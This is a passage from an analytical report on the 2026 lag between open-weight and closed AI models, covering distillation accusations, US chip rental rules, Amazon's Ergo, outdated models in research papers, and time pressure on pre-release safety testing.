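t = ln(1/f) / ln(g × r) years.

The table applies this to a follower with a tenth of the computing power. That fraction and the fourfold growth in the last column are illustrative assumptions.

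| Gain per year | Computing needed after 7.5 months | Wait if the follower's computing is fixed | Wait if it grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 25 months | 11 months |
| 4 | 42% | 20 months | 10 months |
| 6 | 33% | 15 months | 9 months |
| 20 | 15% | 9 months | 6 months |
| 60 | 8% | 7 months | 5 months |

At a gain of 6, cheaper training and a growing supply of chips would let a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing catch up in about nine months. That is close to the seven and a half months open models have actually taken, which would leave only a modest role for distillation. But if the follower had a fiftieth of the computing, the wait would be 15 months, and something else would have to explain the difference. Outsiders don't know the real ratio for most pairs of models, so the calculation can't settle the question.

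Amazon estimates that Ergo's base model is 19.6 times as compute-efficient as Kimi K2's on code and 5.9 times as efficient on documents (Paul, 2026, *Amazon launches Ergo*). Moonshot released Kimi K2 about 17 months before Ergo, so these gains are equivalent to roughly 8-fold and 4-fold a year. Those rates fall on either side of Epoch AI's figure of 6-fold a year, but they are based on Amazon's estimates for its own product.

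### The dispute over distillation

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (8 September 2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also say DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

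The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024. Some requests went through resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which bypass the American companies' regional restrictions. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies advised American companies to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

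Billions of tokens is very little compared with the trillions used in pretraining, but about right for fine-tuning. The 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for R1 would total 4 billion tokens if they averaged 5,000 each.

The published details do not fully support the accusation. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of them came out after R1, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the alleged period. The models released after R1 could have helped with later versions of DeepSeek's models but not with the original R1. The list also omits o1, the model R1 was catching up with.

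The agencies also report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5's release, and Fable 5 was offline for part of that time. The data could have improved the last stage of training, but K3's pretraining must have been finished or nearly finished when Fable 5 was released.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It had already claimed in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. American developers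 do build on Chinese work in other ways. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent ones basing products on Chinese open models.

The two governments had discussed this privately in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using it to build a competitor.

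A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show how common distillation is. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times. Most of the examples Reuters describes involve smaller models and narrow skills. They are good evidence that Chinese developers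 distil American models, but it is hard to tell from them how much distillation adds to a flagship such as Kimi K3.

Lambert suspects that constant distillation explains much of how followers catch up, but expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning takes over, because a model then learns from its own attempts. The OpenThoughts-Agent result, in which the strongest teacher model produced a poor student model, also suggests that followers gain less than expected from access to the best American model.

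Better safeguards against distillation have now provided a rough test of how much followers depend on it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and that one person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on the safeguards. Before the new chip rules, Z.AI had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, so the safeguards delayed it by perhaps a month or two. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which reuses an existing 750-billion-parameter model and, by the company's account, performs like models three or four times the size. A developer that relied on distillation for most of its progress would probably have had a larger setback.

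### Chips and the rule of 19 November

US export controls had limited which chips Chinese companies could import, but they could still rent the same chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule restricted those rentals too. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), says the rule aims to prevent companies from getting round the existing controls through remote computing in third countries.

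According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Significant means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, added up across linked data centres. A chip's units are its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An NVIDIA H100 has about 990 × 16, or 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Hugging Face had 768 H100s available for Open-R1, and Ai2 used 1,024 for Olmo 3. Computing below the limit is therefore far too little to train a flagship model.

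Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for buyers with an American headquarters or parent.

People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The same rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are already approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has delayed its next model and that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028.

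If Moonshot's new models kept arriving equally far behind the closed frontier, doubling the interval between releases would add three months to its average lag, because the average age of its latest model would rise from three months to six. The increase would probably be larger, since a company with less computing power also improves less with each release. In the earlier calculation, a follower whose computing power stops growing waits 15 months instead of nine at a yearly gain of 6. Other open developers could normally fill the gap, but most of the strongest are Chinese and face the same rule.

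These are expectations, and the rule requires a licence rather than banning the business outright. Still, they suggest that computing is a large part of the explanation. The safeguards against distillation seem to have delayed Z.AI by a month or two, while Moonshot thinks losing its rented chips would delay each major release by at least six months.

### Whether models become a commodity

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can sell access to it. The model becomes a commodity, a product that buyers choose on price because one seller's version is as good as another's, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. A closed developer can then charge much more only for what the open model can't do. If open models catch up within months, the closed developer has only those months to earn back the cost of training. Cloutier and colleagues call this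 prospect disastrous for the leading companies' profit margins, though they are less pessimistic about whether it will happen.

Mozilla has the most evidence that open models are staying close to closed ones. On 1 September 2026, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of its price, and two points behind Claude Fable 5, at 30% of its price. The lowest price for a model of about GPT-4's ability had fallen roughly 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold each year. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights.

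Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that Mozilla campaigns for open models, and that its chief technology officer reportedly described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy. OpenRouter is also an unusual sample, because its figures leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and counting tokens gives cheap tokens the same weight as expensive ones. The three-point gap didn't last either, because Fable 5.1 came out on the day of Mozilla's comparison and beat the previous leader by three points.

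DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August, the first increase that Mozilla has recorded for an open model. Customers can move to another host when this happens, a protection that buyers of closed models don't have.

Revenue is the strongest evidence so far against the commodity argument. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it made Claude Code, its coding agent, generally available in May 2025. Throughout that time, open models were cheaper and never more than several months behind. The SemiAnalysis team found that Kimi K3 might score higher than Fable 5 on the team's own tests, but its staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They credit both the model and the software Anthropic built around it.

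Lambert supports open models but also pays for the most capable closed one. Lambert argues that a task becomes very cheap once an open model can do it, but by then the best closed models can do more valuable tasks. Last year's abilities can become a commodity while customers keep paying a premium for new ones, as long as enough of their work is still too hard for the cheaper models.

Mozilla's own figures show where that premium might come from. Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work. On the usual Elo scale, a judge would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Only 17% named poor model performance as a challenge, while 27% named computing costs and 23% named the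 difficulty of deploying and hosting. For many businesses, the few months' difference in ability matters less than having someone else run the model.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon is well placed to sell that service. It released Ergo on 1 December 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, with free weights that companies can modify and use commercially. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) explains that Amazon can give the model away and still make money by running it, which is harder for a company that only makes models. Amazon also designs its own chips and has tuned Ergo to run fast on them. It will keep selling Anthropic's models through the same cloud service, so it earns money whether customers choose open or closed models.

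Matt Wood, who leads AI at Amazon's cloud business, told Fried that there was a gap for a capable open-weight model from a trusted American organisation. NVIDIA, Meta, Arcee AI and Reflection also offer open-weight models. Ergo was the first model from a "production line" that Amazon started building about 11 months earlier, so a rich company with its own data centres can now get close to the best open models in under a year.

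Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its rivals, including some on private tasks from its own businesses that it keeps out of training.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public, coding) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 9.3 |
| AI SWE (private, coding) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
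| Ultra Long Horizon (private) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 |

On DeepSWE the models look like a commodity, and the open ones come out ahead. On the other three tests the newest closed models are far better. FrontierSWE is public, so training towards known questions can't be the only reason the results differ. Amazon's private tasks may favor Ergo, which Amazon built for such work, but that doesn't affect the comparison between Kimi and the closed models. On AI SWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.5 from April but clearly loses to GPT-6 Astra from September, so it is probably 2 to 6.5 months behind on private coding tasks.

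Ergo costs $1.41 and takes 14.3 minutes per AI SWE task, against $1.58 and 21.7 minutes for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Whether it is cheaper than Opus 5.5 in practice depends on what a failure costs. Ergo fails 34.6% of tasks, so if a person has to redo each failed task for $50, its real cost is $1.41 + 0.346 × $50, or $18.71 per task. Opus 5.5 fails 14.7%, which adds $7.35 per task. A customer could therefore pay up to $11.36 per task for Opus 5.5, about eight times Ergo's price, and be no worse off. If a failed task costs nothing because the agent can try again, most of that premium disappears.

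### If companies hold their models back

A company that keeps its best model internal stops rivals from distilling it or learning what it can do. But the company also gives up the customers who pay most for new abilities, and open models may catch up with the models it still sells. Keeping the model internal makes sense only if it is worth more inside the company, for example because it speeds up research, or if releasing it would be too dangerous.

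Delaying releases already gives closed developers some of this protection. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable, longer than the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed frontier in early December. Outsiders can't train on a model's answers while it is internal, though ideas can still leak through staff who change jobs or talk to friends.

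Open developers could also stop publishing weights. Moonshot and Z.AI have to compete with every host that offers their models, and rising training costs may make that harder to accept. If the Chinese developers all stopped, Ergo would be the best current open model. By Raschka's figures, the lag on 3 December would then have been 177 days instead of 93. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

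Weights already downloaded would keep working, so prices for existing abilities would stay low. The loss would grow as those models aged. Researchers would notice it early, because most of the R1 reproductions started from Alibaba's Qwen models, and Lambert describes Qwen as the default for language-model research. American open-weight models could replace Qwen, but one as large as Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, is far too large for most university groups to train.

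## 2026: evaluations that describe superseded models

A study of a language model often appears after the developer has released a newer one. In 2026 several research groups measured how common this is. In one sample that runs to November 2026, the typical paper appeared more than 15 months after the release of the newest model it tested, and nine in ten appeared after that model's successor had been released.

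### How far behind the frontier papers test

The biggest audit comes from Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*. They searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026. A DeepSeek model read the titles and abstracts of 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 that tested a named language model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. For each paper the researchers took the strongest model tested and calculated

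gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the paper's model.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers with usable data. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the gap represents roughly ten months of progress. But among the 746 papers that gave test dates, the median was only 3.52 points, or about three and a half months.

The two figures for the gap imply very different scores. Suppose a paper reports that a model solved 20% of a test as steep as ARC-AGI. By the ECI formula, the best model at the time would have solved about two-thirds of it if the gap was 10.45 points, but only about a third if the gap was 3.52.

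Gringras and Salahshoor don't explain the difference, but their other results suggest a cause. Fewer than a fifth of the papers they could read in full gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The result depends heavily on this assumption.

| Assumed days from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth in the gap (points a year) |
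|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 | 3.83 | 1.83 |

If the assumed date is too late, the calculation compares a paper with models that didn't exist when the researchers ran their tests. For journals, 180 days looks too short. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) found that a typical journal article came out 137 days after submission, which would leave only six weeks for testing, analysis and writing. For preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal, 180 days could be too long.

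The papers that state a test date also differ from the others. They come from the quarter of the sample whose full text was available, which contains more papers from 2023 and 2024 and fewer from 2026. Papers published in 2024 have a median gap of 2.21 points, compared with 14.01 for those published in 2025 or later. Researchers careful enough to record a test date may also be more likely to choose a current model.

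Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers would help separate these explanations. If the median came out near 10 points, the assumed dates would explain most of the difference. If it were about 3.5, the difference would come from the papers themselves. Until someone does this calculation, the best estimate is that the typical paper is between three and ten months behind.

It is also unclear which model authors mean by "ChatGPT". In 1,897 of the papers, the main model has no version number, and the audit counts it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. Gringras and Salahshoor found a more specific name in the full text of 189 of these papers. The audit's assumption had overstated the gap in 119 of the 189 and never understated it. Correcting those 189 papers left the overall median unchanged, but excluding every paper with an unversioned mention lowered it to 7.49. Assuming that authors used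 the best model ChatGPT offered at the time, on any plan, lowered it to 2.21.

Some papers trail because they test a weaker model from the same family. The audit found 4,014 papers for which the developer had released a stronger model in the family within 90 days of the tested one. The tested models trailed the stronger ones by a median of 12.63 points. In 2,588 of these papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose recorded release dates are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, puts the pair outside the 90-day window and cuts the median to 8.54. The audit is good evidence that many papers test weak models, but its exact figures can shift a lot with small changes to the data.

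### Whether the lag is still growing

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the gap widens by about 4 points a year, while Gabashvili finds that the typical age of tested models at publication has stopped rising. Her sample has 1,845 publications, mostly journal articles, that compare models with each other or with a standard. The median time from the release of the newest identifiable model in each paper to the paper's first appearance online was 474 days.

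| Year of publication | Median model age (days) | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 323 | 365 | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 | 579 | 654 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 | 819 | 996 | 91.9% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 531 | 1,048 | 1,295 | 97.0% |

The figure for 2023 is low partly because the technology was new. A model released in late 2022 couldn't be much more than a year old by the end of 2023. Gabashvili's sources also changed: almost all the 2024 papers came from existing reviews, and almost all the 2026 papers came from new searches. Among papers found by searching, the median was 537 days in 2025 and 523 in 2026, so the change of method doesn't explain the levelling-off between those years. The rise from 2024 to 2025 is less certain, because only two of the 2024 papers came from searches.

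In a third study, the lag was still rising in mid-2026. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 medical records from PubMed and could date the newest named model in 5,775 of them. The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

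Some increase is inevitable if researchers keep using the same models, because a model with no new versions gets one quarter older every quarter. The team therefore calculated what would have happened if researchers had kept the 2023 mix of model families. The average lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter, while the real figure was 0.329. The share of the ageing that researchers avoided by moving to newer models was

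1 − 0.329 / 0.753 = 56%.

The three results are more compatible than they look. Gabashvili reports a median, which describes the typical paper, while Bin Tareaf and colleagues report an average, which a minority of very old models can pull upwards. Gabashvili's table shows such a minority growing. In a quarter of the papers from 2026, the newest model tested was at least about two years and ten months old.

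Unversioned names probably exaggerate the rise in the average medical lag. More than a third of the dated records name GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT, which the study treats as one discontinued family, but a doctor who tested "ChatGPT" in 2025 was probably using a newer model. The rise doesn't depend on those records alone, since the lag also grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter among families that still had new releases in 2024 or later.

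The gap in ECI points can widen even if the age in days stays the same, because the frontier now moves faster. A model that was the best available when it was released 531 days ago would trail by about 9 points if the frontier moved by 6 points a year, as it did before reasoning models. At 14 points a year, it would trail by about 20.

The age of the model in a typical paper has therefore levelled off at about a year and a half, but a model of that age is now much further behind the newest ones. A separate analysis of 5,343 medical papers by Kim and colleagues, which Gabashvili cites, found a median model age of 14.2 months, the same as Gabashvili's figure for health research.

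*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, counts a model as superseded if the public could already use a successor from the same family when the record appeared. The older model may still be on sale, and the record's result may still be right.

### Where the time goes

Peer review accounts for less than half of the delay between a model's release and the publication of its evaluation. In the 545 journal articles that Gabashvili could trace from submission to publication, the tested model was typically 299 days old when the journal received the paper, and publication took another 137 days. Of the articles published after a successor's release, 81% were also submitted after it.

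The models tested in preprints had a median age of 218 days at posting. After adjustment for the papers' year and source, they were 109 days younger than those in journal submissions, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Gabashvili found no clear sign that human grading or complicated study designs caused the delay, but she could not tell who or what had done the grading in 60% of the papers.

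Randomised trials are especially concerning because doctors and regulators trust them most. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that trials tested models a median of 4.6 quarters older than those in other studies. They attribute this to the choice of model rather than the length of trials. Among studies of model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies, but 62% of trials used a family with no new release since 2023.

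The study's evidence for that explanation is weak. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and took two years would count as having chosen a discontinued family, even if the model was current when the trial began. The comparison among current families also hides delays, because the study assigns each paper the latest version of the named family available at publication. A trial that used the first GPT-4 and was published much later would therefore seem as up to date as one that used the last GPT-4. Half of the 22 trials in that comparison named GPT-4. Half of all the trials that named a model gave no exact version, so some of the apparent preference for old models may only reflect authors writing "ChatGPT" without specifying a version.

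### How long researchers keep using a model

If researchers also abandon models sooner than they used to, they have less time to build on each other's results. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models across 108,514 papers that cited them. A language model separated the papers that used a model in their research from those that only mentioned it.

Trišović fitted a curve to each model's yearly use, u, as a function of its age in years, t:

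u = b₀ + b₁t + b₂t².

If the curve rises and then falls, it peaks at t = −b₁ / (2b₂). The time to that peak was 27% shorter with each later release year, and the period during which use stayed above half its peak shrank by 23% a year.

The data end in 2025, so a model that was still gaining users at that point has no peak to measure. Leaving such models out could make recent ones look short-lived, because only those that rose quickly would have peaked by then. The direct effect must be small, though, because Trišović excluded only three models for this reason, only one of them from 2023.

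A less visible form of the same problem could matter much more. Newer models have fewer years of data, and a peak counts only if it falls within those years.

| Release year | Peak use (years after release) | Years of data | Peak as a share of those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 | 7 | 57% |
| 2020 | 3.4 | 6 | 57% |
| 2021 | 2.9 | 5 | 58% |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 4 | 50% |
| 2023 | 1.5 | 3 | 50% |

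Every group peaks at or slightly past the middle of its data. If peaks always fell at the same share of the available years, the time to peak would shrink by 19% a year even if researchers' behavior didn't change. The curve is especially unreliable for 2023, since a parabola can pass exactly through any three points. Databases may also have been missing some papers from late 2025, which would make use appear to fall in the last year.

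Trišović checked for this by keeping only models with at least four years of data. The effect fell from 27% to 18% but stayed statistically significant. Trišović argues that an artefact would have shrunk towards zero. But the number of years of data still falls from seven to four among the remaining models, which alone could produce a decline of 17% a year.

A more flexible curve, which can be asymmetrical, gives better evidence that some of the shortening is real. It puts the peak at 4.3 years for models from 2019 and 1.6 years for those from 2022. With only four years of data, the 2019 models would still have been rising, whereas the 2022 models had already peaked. Cutting every model's history to its first four years would give a fair comparison. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to believe that models fall out of use sooner, but not that the rate is 27% a year.

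The newest models in the study date from 2023, so it includes no reasoning models. Applying its trend to them would be a guess.

### Which findings survive a new model

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change.

A finding that a model can do something usually holds for its successor as a minimum, though not always. The updated DeepSeek-R1, for example, was better at maths than the original but slightly worse at factual recall. A finding that "AI" can't do something is much less likely to last, because a single stronger model can refute it. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than the models tested, and this is becoming more common.

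The audit found no clear difference between the models used in papers with negative conclusions and those used in papers with positive ones. The models in the negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. So readers can't dismiss negative results as a group for using worse models, though any one of them may be out of date.

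The set-up can matter as much as the model. To illustrate this, Gringras and Salahshoor take Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and multiply it by the estimated effects of nine downgrades, such as turning off reasoning, removing tools and using a cheaper model. This reduces the score to 9.9%. The figure is only illustrative, because just three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those also changes the model version. It still shows why papers should report whether reasoning was on. Of the 524 papers that tested a model able to reason and were available in full, only 21% reported this.

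Findings about tests tend to last longer than findings about models. Noisy scores on a 30-question exam and test questions leaking into training data will still be problems when nobody uses the models that revealed them. It is harder to tell whether comparisons between ways of working, such as a doctor with and without a model, will last. A better model could help the doctor more, or it could do so well alone that the doctor adds nothing.

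Even checking an old result can become impossible. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes an attempt to re-query the 15 models named in one study. On 17 August 2026, ten no longer responded, including Gemma 3 12B, which the hosting service had retired a month earlier. Google published that model's weights, so a researcher with suitable hardware could still run it, but nobody outside the company that developed a closed model can do the same.

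### Whether better reporting would help

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, prompts, number of runs and other details. They want journals to reject papers that omit three core items: the model version, the kind of claim the paper makes (for example, about the frontier or about a cheap model in everyday use), and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that this would add about two sentences to a typical paper.

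The test date is missing from that core, which is strange because the researchers' own headline figure depends so much on guessing it. The checklist's full specification instead has journals reject papers that omit the model version or the test date. The researchers acknowledge they haven't reconciled the two rules. The second is better for measuring lag. A date also helps identify the model, because companies can change what a name refers to. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) notes that several of the twelve papers give results for a name such as GPT-4o without a run date, so readers can't tell which version produced them.

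Journals don't enforce the checklists they already have. Reporting rules for medical AI require the model's version, but only half of the randomised trials in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' sample gave one in the title or abstract. Still, the share of medical records with enough detail to identify the model rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026.

A checklist can show readers that a study used an old model, but it doesn't get newer models tested. To address that, Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders pay for access to current models. This would help if cost is what holds researchers back, but nobody has shown that it is, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not measure its effect. Much of the literature uses GPT-4o or GPT-4 long after cheaper and stronger models came out, and habit, ethics approvals and slow writing could explain that as well as price.

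Even if every journal article in Gabashvili's sample had appeared on the day the journal received it, 74% of those evaluating a model with a known successor would still have come out after the successor's release. Preprints are worth encouraging, but most of the avoidable delay comes before submission.

Rerunning the tests looks more promising. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* counts a paper as refreshed only if its authors explicitly repeated some or all of the evaluation on a successor model after the original tests. Repeating an evaluation may take an afternoon when a program does the grading, but it takes much more work when experts have to grade the answers again, and researchers can't simply restart a clinical trial. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. This would keep the trial current, but pooling the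 results from two models gives an estimate of their mixed effects, so the trial would need more patients to measure the newer model's effect.

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that an evaluation score should come with its scope, the strength of the evidence, and a "validity window" after which it expires. A fixed number of months would suit the field badly, because the gaps between record-setting models have ranged from 16 days to more than 100. It would make more sense to review a claim when a new model beats the tested one by a set amount. A result about what models can't do would need frequent review, while one about what a model can do might need none.

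Gabashvili also sensibly warns against treating a model's newness as a measure of quality, which would discourage people from repeating earlier work or studying an old model on purpose. If an author reports the date of the last test, readers can tell whether an old model was a deliberate choice or the result of slow publication.

### Testing before release

Safety testers can have too little time, since their results are most useful before a model's public release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one said they found some dangerous capabilities only after two. Also in April 2025, METR said it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time, using only simple agent setups, and expected more effort to produce higher scores.

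Short tests are therefore likely to underestimate what a model can do. A tester with a week can show that a model can do something dangerous, but has little basis for concluding that it can't.

Test periods are hard to compare because evaluators rarely describe their working conditions. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed evaluation reports and found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and their type of access to the model. It proposes a standard card covering six subjects, including the evaluators' resources. The number of days they had and whether they tested the final version would fit there.

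By late 2026 some outsiders were working inside the companies. METR spent eleven weeks (77 days) at Anthropic, studying how much AI speeds up research rather than clearing a model for release. A new model took first place on the ECI about every 52 days, so an investigation of that length for each leading model would usually finish after the next one had come out.

Evaluators who stay at a company can avoid some of this delay. They can learn its systems and prepare their tests before a model is ready, then spend the last weeks testing the model itself. Everyone else benefits less from this arrangement if the company can redact what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

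More time is of limited use if the tests are too easy. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 9% on AIME 2024, and 258 days later the updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 91%. Newer tests don't necessarily last longer. On FrontierSWE v2, GPT-5.5 scored 9%, and GPT-6 Astra, released 133 days after it, scored 66%.

The ECI formula gives a rough idea of how long a test can separate the best models. If the frontier rises by r points a year and the test has slope α, the leading score goes from 10% to 90% in

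2 ln 9 / (αr) years.

For a test about as steep as ARC-AGI, α is roughly 0.2. Such a test would have lasted 3.7 years at the pace before reasoning models, 6 points a year, but lasts only 1.6 years at 14 points a year. AIME became saturated even faster, probably because developers trained reasoning models heavily on maths.

Safety tests stay useful for even less time. A test can help rule out a dangerous ability only while models fail it. Once they start to pass, evaluators need a harder test or a different argument for safety. METR had to move to harder tasks in 2026 for a similar reason.

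## June to December 2026: forecasts drawn from the trends

Forecasts that extend the trends in lags and task lengths are starting to come due. One of them named an exact day.

### A gap of zero on 3 December

In *Prediction*, published in June 2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026.

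Dborin then repeated the calculation for each of 18 benchmarks. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Coding explained much of the difference, because open models had gone from 15 months behind on the coding index to a month or two behind. The lag had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, or 3.1 months, on 3 December, so the flat average was wrong by a little under two months and the straight line by three. This comparison is rough because Raschka used a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and an average of 18 lags is not the same as the lag on one combined index. The title of Dborin's post also predicted a frontier-level open model on the day itself. Amazon released Ergo two days early, but it was 175 days behind.

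The result depends heavily on one release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and the model matched GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. If no better open model appeared in between, the lag had grown to 194 days by 3 November. The next day Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag fell to 64 days. If Moonshot had waited another five weeks, the lag on 3 December would have been Ergo's 5.8 months. The flat average would then have been off by about a month and the straight line by almost six months.

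### Why a straight line through a lag misleads

Call the date on which closed models first reached the best open model's score the matching date, M. If the lag on day t is L(t), then

M(t) = t − L(t), so dM/dt = 1 − dL/dt.

If the coding lag fell from 15 months to 1.5 months over two years, it shrank by 0.56 months per month, and open developers covered 37.5 months of closed-model progress in 24. They can't keep up that pace for long, because if the lag kept falling after it reached zero, open models would be matching closed models that don't exist yet.

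The gap between open and closed developers will probably start closing more slowly well before it reaches zero, because open developers benefit less from following as they catch up. To overtake the closed developers, an open developer would have to find improvements that nobody else has found.

The predicted date is also sensitive to small errors, because the trend line falls by only 0.56 months per month. A one-month error in today's lag shifts the date when the lag reaches zero by 1.8 months. The early lags are doubtful too, because older models' scores are bunched together, which can make those lags too long and the line too steep.

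Forecasting the open and closed frontiers separately and calculating the lag from them is safer than forecasting the lag directly. On the ECI, the best open score rose by 13.1 points a year from the updated DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3, and the best closed score by 13.4 points a year from o1 to Claude Fable 5. If these nearly equal rates continue, the lag will stay roughly constant, so the trends give no date when open models would catch up.

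### Mollick's forecast for Mythos-class models

Ethan Mollick estimated in June that open models would match Mythos-class models in four to eight months. Mythos is Anthropic's line of larger models. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group of users on 7 April, then Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June.

Mollick's forecast has already come true on the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5, since the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's level was Fable 5.1. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days (4.9 months) after Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was no better than Fable 5, the gap can also be counted from Mythos Preview, which gives 6.9 months and is still within Mollick's range.

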